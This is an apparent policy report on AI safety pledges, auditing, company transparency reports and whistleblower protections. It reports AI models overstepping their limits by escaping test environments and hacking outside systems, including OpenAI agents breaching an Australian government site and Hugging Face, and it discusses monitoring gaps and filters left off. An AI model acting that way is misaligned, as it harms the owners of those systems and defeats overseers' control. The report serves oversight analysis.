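Reporting to the board could still help. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the internal team could have taken such a warning to a board committee instead of relying on executives who were in a hurry. But the accord would not have informed the organisations whose systems the models later entered.

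#### What the auditor checks

Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what each control is intended to do. For example, a developer might have a control that sends an alert whenever a model under test tries to reach the internet, with the alerts going to an inbox that someone reads only on Mondays. An auditor could confirm that the alerts arrive and that someone reads them on Mondays, and conclude that the control is operating as intended, even though a model that reached the internet on a Tuesday would go unnoticed for six days.

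A good auditor would probably point this out, and the board committee might then act on it. But the accord sets no minimum standard that would oblige the auditor to fail the company. The auditor's independence is also in question, because the company picks and pays it.

The signers agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the government may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. These could give auditors a firmer basis for testing companies than each company's intentions, though the companies would still be writing the standards used to test them.

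#### The deadlines

On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House then published the timetable that Stan sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Have its safety team and outside auditor in place, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for the controls, and aim to convene its board committee for a compliance review |

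The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the audits are due. The board committees may meet on the day the standards are due, so their January reviews can hardly be based on an audit. They will probably review policy, checking whether the company has a team, an auditor and a document, rather than how well the controls work.

The roadmap is the only item in the timetable that a company has to announce. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story that quotes the White House statement, describes the roadmap as a process for putting the controls in place. On New Year's Day, an outsider should be able to check whether each company has announced its roadmap. The timetable doesn't require companies to name their auditors, so an outsider may not be able to confirm that a company has hired one.

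Faisal (2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*) adds that companies have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. He also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, rather than with each firm separately. This may save time, but it could also make it harder for officials to see that one company is behind the others, depending on what the forum passes on.

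#### What happens to a company that misses a deadline

The main AI pledges probably impose no formal reporting obligations on their signers. Stan points out that the commitments are still voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing one. The September accord had no enforcement mechanism either, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, and praised the companies for policing themselves.

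The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, has been sterner. In October its four leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the four, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

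If Michael's system works, the government will get information that the accord doesn't oblige anyone to send. A report on each incident would also reveal more about outcomes than a review of whether the controls exist. But the task force has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't fine a company that doesn't report incidents. It can complain in public, and a company that sells to the government or fears new rules might well take that seriously.

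More demanding terms could follow. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks that includes "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its October meeting.

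Every signer of the accord except xAI also signed the 2023 promises, which still apply, and xAI signed at Seoul. A company such as Google or OpenAI has therefore promised to publish a report on a major new model and to give its board an audit of its controls. Neither pledge requires the company to let its auditor check the public report.

### Did anyone sign the Dumfries House Principles?

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, published ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Newspapers called them the King's "Machina Carta". King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential talks followed.

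Press accounts disagree about the companies' role. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories". Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes the companies as putting their names to a statement of values. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the principles only as "developed with" the companies.

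The organiser's announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), does not mention anyone signing the principles. It says representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft were among those who "contributed to the development of the Principles". The only AI executive it quotes, OpenAI's George Osborne, said the company welcomed the principles.

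Ditchley ran the talks and would surely have announced it if most of the world's leading AI developers had signed. On this evidence the companies are contributors rather than signers, and it would be wrong to accuse them later of breaking a promise. They did take part and help write the principles, so critics can fairly quote the text back at them.

It may be difficult to hold signers to these principles. They include that AI is an essential engine of human progress and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", and it is hard to imagine conduct that would breach either. Another principle is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", but this applies to the technology rather than to the company's reporting. A chatbot that tells people it is a chatbot is transparent in this sense, even if the company that built it publishes nothing about its tests.

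Ditchley's announcement contains no reporting requirement and doesn't say who would check compliance. This is consistent with the foundation's description of the principles as values and limits for judging choices, not as a regulatory system. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to put the principles into practice, which would mean being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. A pledge to do that would give its signers much more to report on.

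### The pledges side by side

| Pledge | Signers | What they report | Audience | How often | Outside checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Tests, limits and risks of major new models | Public | For each covered model, with no due date | None | None |
| Elections accord, February 2024 | 20 at the launch | How they deal with deceptive AI content | Public | No schedule | None | None |
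| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later more | Safety framework, how they carry it out, and any role for outsiders | Public, with more detail for trusted parties such as home governments | Framework by February 2025, then no schedule | None required | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Foreign and Indian developers | Aggregated data on how people use AI | Mainly policymakers | No schedule announced | None announced | None announced |
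| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Whether internal controls work | Committee of the company's board | No schedule for reports; committee "aims" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Auditor hired by the company | None |
| Dumfries House, December 2026 | None named | Nothing | None | Never | None | None |

The three pledges from 2023 and 2024 commit signers to public reports but don't require anyone to check them. The 2026 accord requires a check, but the report isn't made public. None of the six pledges combines public reporting with a required check, which a pledge could do by making companies publish at least a summary of the auditor's findings.

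### Why accept such loose terms?

Governments may accept loose terms because they can get them quickly. The accord came out of a single White House meeting, after several companies' models had broken into other people's systems over the summer. Congress, by contrast, is at an impasse on AI, and Trump opposes new legislation. A detailed law could also become outdated. Duball notes that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI.

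This is a reasonable argument for leaving technical details out of a pledge, but a weaker one for leaving out the reporting terms. A list of tests may be out of date within a year, but a one-sentence requirement to publish the auditor's findings within sixty days would still make sense in 2030.

Loose terms also attract more signers. The Seoul signers included Zhipu in China, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. No single regulator has authority over all of them, so without a loose pledge, some might have made no international commitment at all. The list of signers kept by the UK and South Korean governments has continued to grow, most recently in February 2025. The value of these additional signatures depends on whether the companies change what they do. Even with loose terms, some companies don't sign, as the absence of Microsoft and Amazon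 from the 2026 accord shows.

The best argument for voluntary pledges is probably that companies can try out a practice before a law makes it compulsory. Nobody has much experience of auditing an AI developer, and a law written today might require the wrong kind of audit. The accord's signers seem to have had this in mind, since they wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the accord "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with some questions left open.

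Safety frameworks suggest that a voluntary pledge can work as a trial for a legal requirement. Companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish these frameworks, and California required them of large developers in a law passed the following year. By then the leading developers had published theirs, so lawmakers could read them and see what was missing.

The accord doesn't give lawmakers the same chance as the companies to learn from the trial. If six companies hire auditors and all the findings stay with their boards, in a year Congress will know at most that the audits took place. It won't know which methods found problems, what the auditors couldn't access, or whether any company changed a model as a result.

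Critics also worry that a pledge takes the pressure off lawmakers. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, seemed to treat the accord as the solution, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg and Amodei spoke of the accord as a start, but if officials see it as Sacks seemed to, they may not take further action.

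So far the accord doesn't seem to have ended the debate over AI safety in Congress. LaCasse reports that lawmakers expect more debate when the next Congress meets, with Democrats in charge, and that companies are already pitching their own proposals. In early December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress to create a separate AI regulator and require safety disclosures. It is too early to say whether the accord has delayed a law, because Congress was deadlocked before anyone signed it.

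## What regular reports to users and the public exist or have been proposed?

None of the six main pledges gives its signers a standard form for reporting. The G7 group of rich democracies has one for a separate code of conduct, adopted in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. In the code, the G7 asks AI developers to take 11 actions, such as assessing risks and reporting publicly on their systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, designed the form at the G7's request and launched it in February 2025. Some companies also publish their own regular reports, and a few of these reveal more than anything on the OECD's website.

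### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can submit a report if it is based in an eligible country. All OECD members are eligible. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version of the report had 39 questions under seven headings. They covered how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems, documents them for users, governs itself, labels AI-made content, invests in safety research and benefits society.

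The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but they don't check whether its answers are true. The OECD then publishes the full report with the organisation's name and logo, and the organisation must fill in the form again within 12 months.

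The OECD states that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or certify that it follows the code. It can remove an organisation that skips a year, gives false information or acts out of line with its own report. Removal is a penalty of sorts, and the six pledges have none. OECD staff don't check the substance of a report, so they would presumably have to learn of a false answer from somebody else.

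Even the yearly deadline seems loose. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, about a third, including Amazon and SoftBank, had no newer report on the OECD's public list at the end of November 2026. Their old reports were still listed, and all were more than a year old. The OECD's other pages only invite organisations to update their reports annually, so a late company could argue that updates are optional.

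### What the first reports contained

Bogen and colleagues, mostly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, read the 24 reports that the OECD had received by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described organisation-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one dealt mostly with a model.

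The reports contained few numbers. Organisations described how they attack their own models to find flaws, but they rarely gave error rates or benchmark results showing how well this worked. Most also failed to separate what they already did from what they planned to do. A business choosing between two developers could learn that both test their models, but not which of them tests better.

The questions were part of the problem. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer with a yes and a paragraph about its values. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny, which had the most capacity to give details, sometimes gave fewer than smaller firms did. Some answered mostly with links to their own policies and system cards. A company can edit a linked page after the OECD publishes the report, so a reader in 2027 may not see what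 the company vouched for in 2025.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports, was more enthusiastic, calling the framework "a quiet but significant revolution in AI governance". It found some things that no single report would have shown, for example that few organisations beyond the larger firms were using watermarks or similar tools to mark AI content. The best use for such reports may be to show governments what the industry as a whole says it isn't doing, even if customers can't use them to compare two companies.

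### Version 2.0

When the OECD (2026) launched a revised form on 28 May, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it. Six months later, about 20 of them had a report on the public list. Amazon and Mistral were among those that didn't, though they can still submit one.

The new form has different questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications on them and companies that only use them. It also has questions about AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or running code. Several questions now combine boxes to tick with space for an explanation, so readers can count the answers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, counts them for the 31 reports submitted between June and September. Twenty-six of the organisations build or use agents, and 20 of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks.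 The other six didn't, which would probably have been hard to notice in the old form's general prose about risk management.

A ticked box is still only the company's own claim, and a company could truthfully tick it whether it spent a week reviewing each agent or just sent round a checklist.

The OECD had planned a full review of the reports it received by 1 September 2026, but has not published it. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD blog post of 23 November, says the review will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027. Until the review is published, readers have two blog posts and the reports themselves.

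### Companies' own reports

Companies publish a system card when they release a model, so the card can't cover what happens after the release, and a company that releases nothing for a year publishes no card. Some companies therefore also publish yearly reports. Microsoft has published a Responsible AI Transparency Report every year since 2024, and Google has reported yearly on its AI principles since 2019. Microsoft's first report counted 30 responsible-AI tools, with more than 100 features, that the company had released in 2023, but this count doesn't show how often the tools stopped something harmful.

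Anthropic has promised a more demanding report. Version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover every model the public can use, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also list noteworthy departures from the practices it described in the previous report, and any safety goals it missed.

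Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August. In the second, it said it was "less confident" than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what models can do (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If Anthropic had reported only a fixed set of numbers, readers would have seen the scores stop rising without learning that it had become less confident.

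Readers can't judge these reports from the text alone. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on whether AI could automate research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but later evidence supported that conclusion.

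In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a good deal of unpublished data.

### Following one promise through a report

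In its policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters, which the company calls classifier guards, that detect and block dangerous requests. A reader might want to use the Risk Reports to check whether the filters were on.

In its February report, Anthropic described the risk from its models as "very low". The report didn't mention that bioweapon filters were off on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and give feedback, because Anthropic hadn't thought of these platforms as a source of risk. The filters were off for months, across 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

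In August Anthropic disclosed the gap and revised its February assessment from "very low" to "low". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk in the real world, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also disclosed a second failure on the same platforms, involving a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which it had confirmed after an outside tip in April.

So readers couldn't tell in February whether the filters were on everywhere, and learned in August that they hadn't been. It's less clear whether this broke the promise, because the policy doesn't say the filters must cover every place where someone can talk to a model, and Anthropic could argue that it meant only its products. But most people would probably think a filter against bioweapons should also apply to contractors.

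Anthropic seems to have kept its other promise, to report departures from its described practice, but only for the lapses it knew about. It wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Readers also cannot tell whether a company has published all its failures or held back the worst. Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic disclosed without having to, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

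### Reports for users

The August Risk Report runs to 186 pages, so few users will read it. Companies also publish shorter notices and figures that are more useful to users.

Google began publishing counts of government requests for user data in 2010, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their own. A typical report gives the number of requests and how often the company handed over any data. A journalist could use it to decide whether to discuss a confidential source with a chatbot. Users can't learn from the counts whether anyone has asked about their own accounts, and American law lets companies give only broad ranges for national security requests.

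A notice of a policy change is often more useful, provided users get it before the change takes effect. In August 2025 Anthropic told users of its consumer products that it would start training models on their chats unless they opted out, and gave existing users about a month to choose. Users who read the notice could refuse, delete old chats or leave, but those who clicked through it shared their data by default.

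Incident notices matter most to the people whose systems an AI model has entered, because they can check their logs and change their passwords. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models, which a faulty setting in an outside firm's test environment had made possible. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described what the company had changed since. Ordinary users can do less with such a notice, but they might reasonably wait for the follow-up before giving an agent access to a bank account.

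Companies don't always tell the public the full story. In September the Australian government confirmed that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare statistics website. *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Transluce, an outside evaluator, revealed that the agents had also tried to hack other sites. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, though the reports may go to a government instead of the public.

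Figures on harmful use are the hardest for a user to interpret. OpenAI says it made 75,027 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. The increase could mean that abuse rose sharply, that OpenAI had more users and more ways to upload images, or that it got much better at detecting the material. A parent deciding whether a child should use ChatGPT can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

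Dividing the number of bans by the number of users makes companies easier to compare, but the result still depends on how much misuse each company catches. Suppose company A bans 1,000 of its 10 million users for misuse and company B bans 5,000 of its 100 million. B has banned half as large a share of its users as A. But if A catches every misuser and B catches only a quarter of them, B has 20,000 misusers, and misuse is twice as common there as at A. To compare them, a parent would need an estimate of what each company misses. Companies could produce one by checking a random sample of conversations, much as Meta estimates how many of every 10,000 views on Facebook are of content that breaks its rules.

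### A report six months after signing

Nothing described so far shows what a company did about each promise in a particular pledge. Wang and colleagues had trouble finding this out for the 2023 White House promises because companies had often removed old pages or buried them several layers deep in their websites. They propose a report six months after signing, with an entry for each promise, which would save readers from having to search for this information.

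An entry on the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws might show that the company paid only for ordinary software bugs before it signed, began paying for jailbreaks in March, and still excludes its image models. A short entry like this would let readers see what the pledge had changed.

If the White House accord of September 2026 had such a rule, the reports would be due on 29 March 2027. By then each company should have had its outside auditor for three months, and it could at least name the auditor and say what the auditor had been asked to examine.

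A report after six months is too early to show whether a company will keep some promises. Six months into its four-year promise of computing power, for example, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it had set up a team and was hiring. For pledges with a distant end date or none, companies would need to repeat the report every year.

Wang and colleagues also want pledges to state in advance what evidence would show that a company had kept each promise. Otherwise, when the company writes its report, it will naturally pick whatever evidence it has.

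### Standard indicators and change logs

Bogen and colleagues want the Hiroshima form to include more questions that call for numbers and to set some minimum expectations. For example, they suggest asking companies whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who has authority to decide in a high-risk situation. Companies would also mark which parts of a report an outsider had audited and separate current practice from plans. If every company answered the same specific questions, readers could compare companies, as outside researchers already try to do with the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

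The companies in the first Hiroshima reporting cycle strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. They have a point about counts of failures, because a company that looks harder will find more. The argument is much weaker for facts such as the date of a model's last outside test, where a company looks bad only if it has gone too long without one.

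A public log of changes to commitments would let readers see when a company weakens a promise, without having to compare old versions of the document. Anthropic keeps one for its safety framework, which went through five versions between February and July 2026. The first of these dropped an earlier commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic explained the change in the policy itself, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

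Anthropic also archives the old wording of its safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, by 1 January 2027. It marked the goal as completed on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. A reader can use the archived text to confirm that the company didn't quietly make the target easier, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the target.

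Other goals are harder to check even with a log. One was to write a "comprehensive internal report" on data retention. Anthropic marked it as complete in April after sending the report to its leadership, but the public can't read the report. The goals are also explicitly not hard commitments, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, so missing one would embarrass the company but wouldn't break a promise.

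### Cost, secrecy and good news

Reporting takes staff time, which small firms have less of. Of the 17 organisations that helped to develop the Hiroshima framework, fewer than half submitted a report in the first cycle, which suggests that even supporters found reporting easy to put off. The simpler form and the separate questions for different kinds of company are a sensible response. The largest developers have little excuse, because they already write most of this material for customers and regulators. Several participants also told the OECD that filling in the form had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. The length of the reports may be a more serious problem than the work of writing them, because a 186-page report that hardly anyone finishes does little to expose a broken promise.

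Security is a better reason to withhold information. A detailed description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. But the company could usually disclose whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and when that programme was last tested, without helping anyone break in. Wang and colleagues argue that companies can probably release some more information without harming their finances, reputation or security.

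Trade secrets are a harder case because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a real one or just something embarrassing. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for reasons that include legal concerns, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company must mark every redaction in the public report and try to give a brief reason. Readers can then ask about the missing material, which they can't do when a company leaves out a topic without saying so. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted version, so some of them could notice an improper redaction.

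Companies also like to report good news. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of a planned yearly series. In its foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, promises "an honest accounting". The foreword also describes an Ebola response, prenatal clinics in Burkina Faso and a Colombian worker who got to cook with their mother. These examples may all be true, but Anthropic chose them, and a reader can't work out from them how often the technology failed or did harm.

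The usual answer is to set the questions in advance and include some about failures, as Anthropic did for its Risk Reports. This can put a candid company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's disclosure about its filters led to a headline about 133 million unprotected chats, while a rival with the same gap that didn't report it would have avoided such a headline. If every signer of a pledge had to answer the same questions about failures, candid companies would at least not be alone in disclosing them.

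## What reports to employees have been proposed, and can employees act as a check?

Employees can compare a company's public promises with what happens at work, which outside readers cannot do. For example, an engineer who knew that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractor platforms could have noticed that the company's February risk report omitted this, but only if they had read the report.

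Employees can act as a check on a company's pledge only if they know what the company has told others and can object without ruining themselves. Most proposals since 2024 aim to protect employees who object, and few would require a company to tell its staff anything.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, says he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

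After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 18 May that he was "embarrassed" and that the company would change the agreement, as TechRepublic reported. He also wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company has since dropped the policy. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate it.

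Altman may well be right that OpenAI never carried out the threat. But the threat could silence former employees without being carried out, and nobody can count how many signed and kept quiet.

The case shows that staff can force a change, since OpenAI backed down within days of the exposure. But it took someone willing to lose most of his family's savings, and few people would accept that loss.

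### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. All four still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Employees are among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws are little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

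The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not use agreements to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
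4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already given up the kind of agreement that the first principle describes. It now has an anonymous reporting line, but the line falls short of the second principle because OpenAI's own compliance team runs it. No major developer seems to have accepted the fourth principle, and OpenAI's current policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

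A company can fairly object to the fourth principle because somebody has to decide when a process has failed, and an employee who lost the argument will tend to think it has. Without that principle, though, a company can run a process that rejects every concern. The signers offered a compromise under which staff would have to try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

European law already has something similar. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, the law may protect staff who go public if nobody acted on an earlier report in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

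### Publishing the rules for whistleblowers

In July 2025 AIWI began a more modest campaign, asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. WIN (2025), a network of whistleblowing organisations that supported the campaign, noted that only OpenAI had done so. In *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, AIWI demanded at least the text of each policy. It also wanted evidence that the policy worked, such as the number of reports, how the company resolved them, and what share of the people who made them had since left the company.

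Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that one company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. But in December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its safety framework. AIWI welcomed the policy but called it partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In January 2026, OpenAI published a broader policy, which AIWI judged the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

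OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) shows why such documents are worth making public. If an employee reports misconduct such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Credible allegations go to an investigation team. If an employee raises a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people have already decided. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation.

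The list of safety concerns includes failure to follow OpenAI's own safety framework, which counts as misconduct only if it was intentional. So a tester who finds that a team forgot a required test can expect a review, while one who can show that a manager skipped it on purpose can expect an investigation.

This is reasonable up to a point, because people who work on AI safety often disagree in good faith, and they would not speak freely in meetings if every disagreement led to an investigation. But whether the company ran a test it had promised to run is a question of fact that an investigator could answer.

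None of the six developers that AIWI rated in 2025 published evidence on how well its whistleblowing system worked. Asking for such evidence is reasonable, since 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published figures on whistleblowing cases. But a company with no reports may have no problems, or it may have frightened its staff out of reporting them. A survey of whether employees trust the system would help distinguish these cases. AIWI's interviews suggest that many people at AI companies don't know or understand the rules, and one respondent wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

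### What companies tell their own staff

Google employees have asked for information about the company's work and protection for those who criticise it. In the spring of 2018 several thousand of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. That August the press revealed that Google had been developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that most of the staff had known nothing about. About 1,400 employees signed a second letter, which asked for enough information to make ethical choices about their work and for a role in ethics reviews.

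Google later abandoned Dragonfly, but it doesn't seem to have given staff any general right to know what they are building. Employees have continued to ask for disclosure. In 2025, Microsoft staff campaigning over Gaza asked the company to disclose all its ties to the Israeli military and to commission an independent audit. They got the published findings of two reviews, which was less than they had asked for. In February 2026, hundreds of Google employees called on their company to disclose and end its work for US immigration agencies.

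Companies have been more willing to drop a contract than to promise employees a list of their remaining contracts. Customers, especially military ones, often insist on secrecy, and a list sent to tens of thousands of employees will leak to the press. A company could still tell employees what kinds of customers it serves and which uses it has refused, and it could let engineers ask what a project is for before they join it.

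Safety reports are easier to share, and Anthropic has gone furthest in doing so. Its 2024 safety framework promised to give staff summaries of its assessments of dangerous abilities and safeguards. Anthropic could easily ask the employees who now see its unredacted risk reports whether the parts about their own work are right. Companies less often tell staff about breaches. OpenAI shares employees' reports only with those who need to know, so a tester may never learn that a colleague reported a skipped test. This protects the people involved, but the company could circulate a short anonymous summary of each confirmed breach.

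### What California gives employees

California made some of these requests law in September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53. Most of the statute covers what developers must publish, but one chapter covers employees.

The bill protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. Safety testers probably qualify, but salespeople don't. Contractors aren't covered either, and a legislative analysis for the California Legislature lists their removal among the amendments. This leaves a gap, because the people chatting with Anthropic's unfiltered models were contractors.

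A covered employee may report two kinds of thing:

- **A catastrophic danger.** The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must come from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading control.
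- **A breach of SB 53's own transparency rules.** For large developers this includes failing to follow their published safety framework, so a tester can report a broken promise without having to show that anyone was in danger.

The employee can take either to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists.

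Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. Employees need only act in good faith to use it. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

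These intervals are long for the industry. If a tester reports on 5 January that the company is about to release a model without a required test, the directors might not see the report until the end of March. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly finished its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A quarterly deadline is therefore more useful for showing directors a pattern across reports than for stopping a launch.

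The protection against retaliation looks stronger. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. That standard is harder to meet than the employee's. A court can also temporarily halt the retaliation, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The company must notify every covered employee of these rights.

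Before SB 53, California already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law to a government agency or within the company, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on that draft. SB 53 leaves those rights in place for staff it doesn't cover. Its main additions are the anonymous channel with its updates, and protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The "Right to Warn" signers had complained that reports of this second kind were unprotected.

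From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly summary of employees' reports, with identifying details removed, which will give the public some information about them. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

### The warnings before the break-ins

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes the best-documented recent case of employees trying to act as a check. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The newspaper saw the messages. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the two employees said the company added no safeguards.

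Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site that retold the story, includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, said OpenAI took all safety reports seriously and had internal channels for them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some development work to strengthen safety in research and testing.

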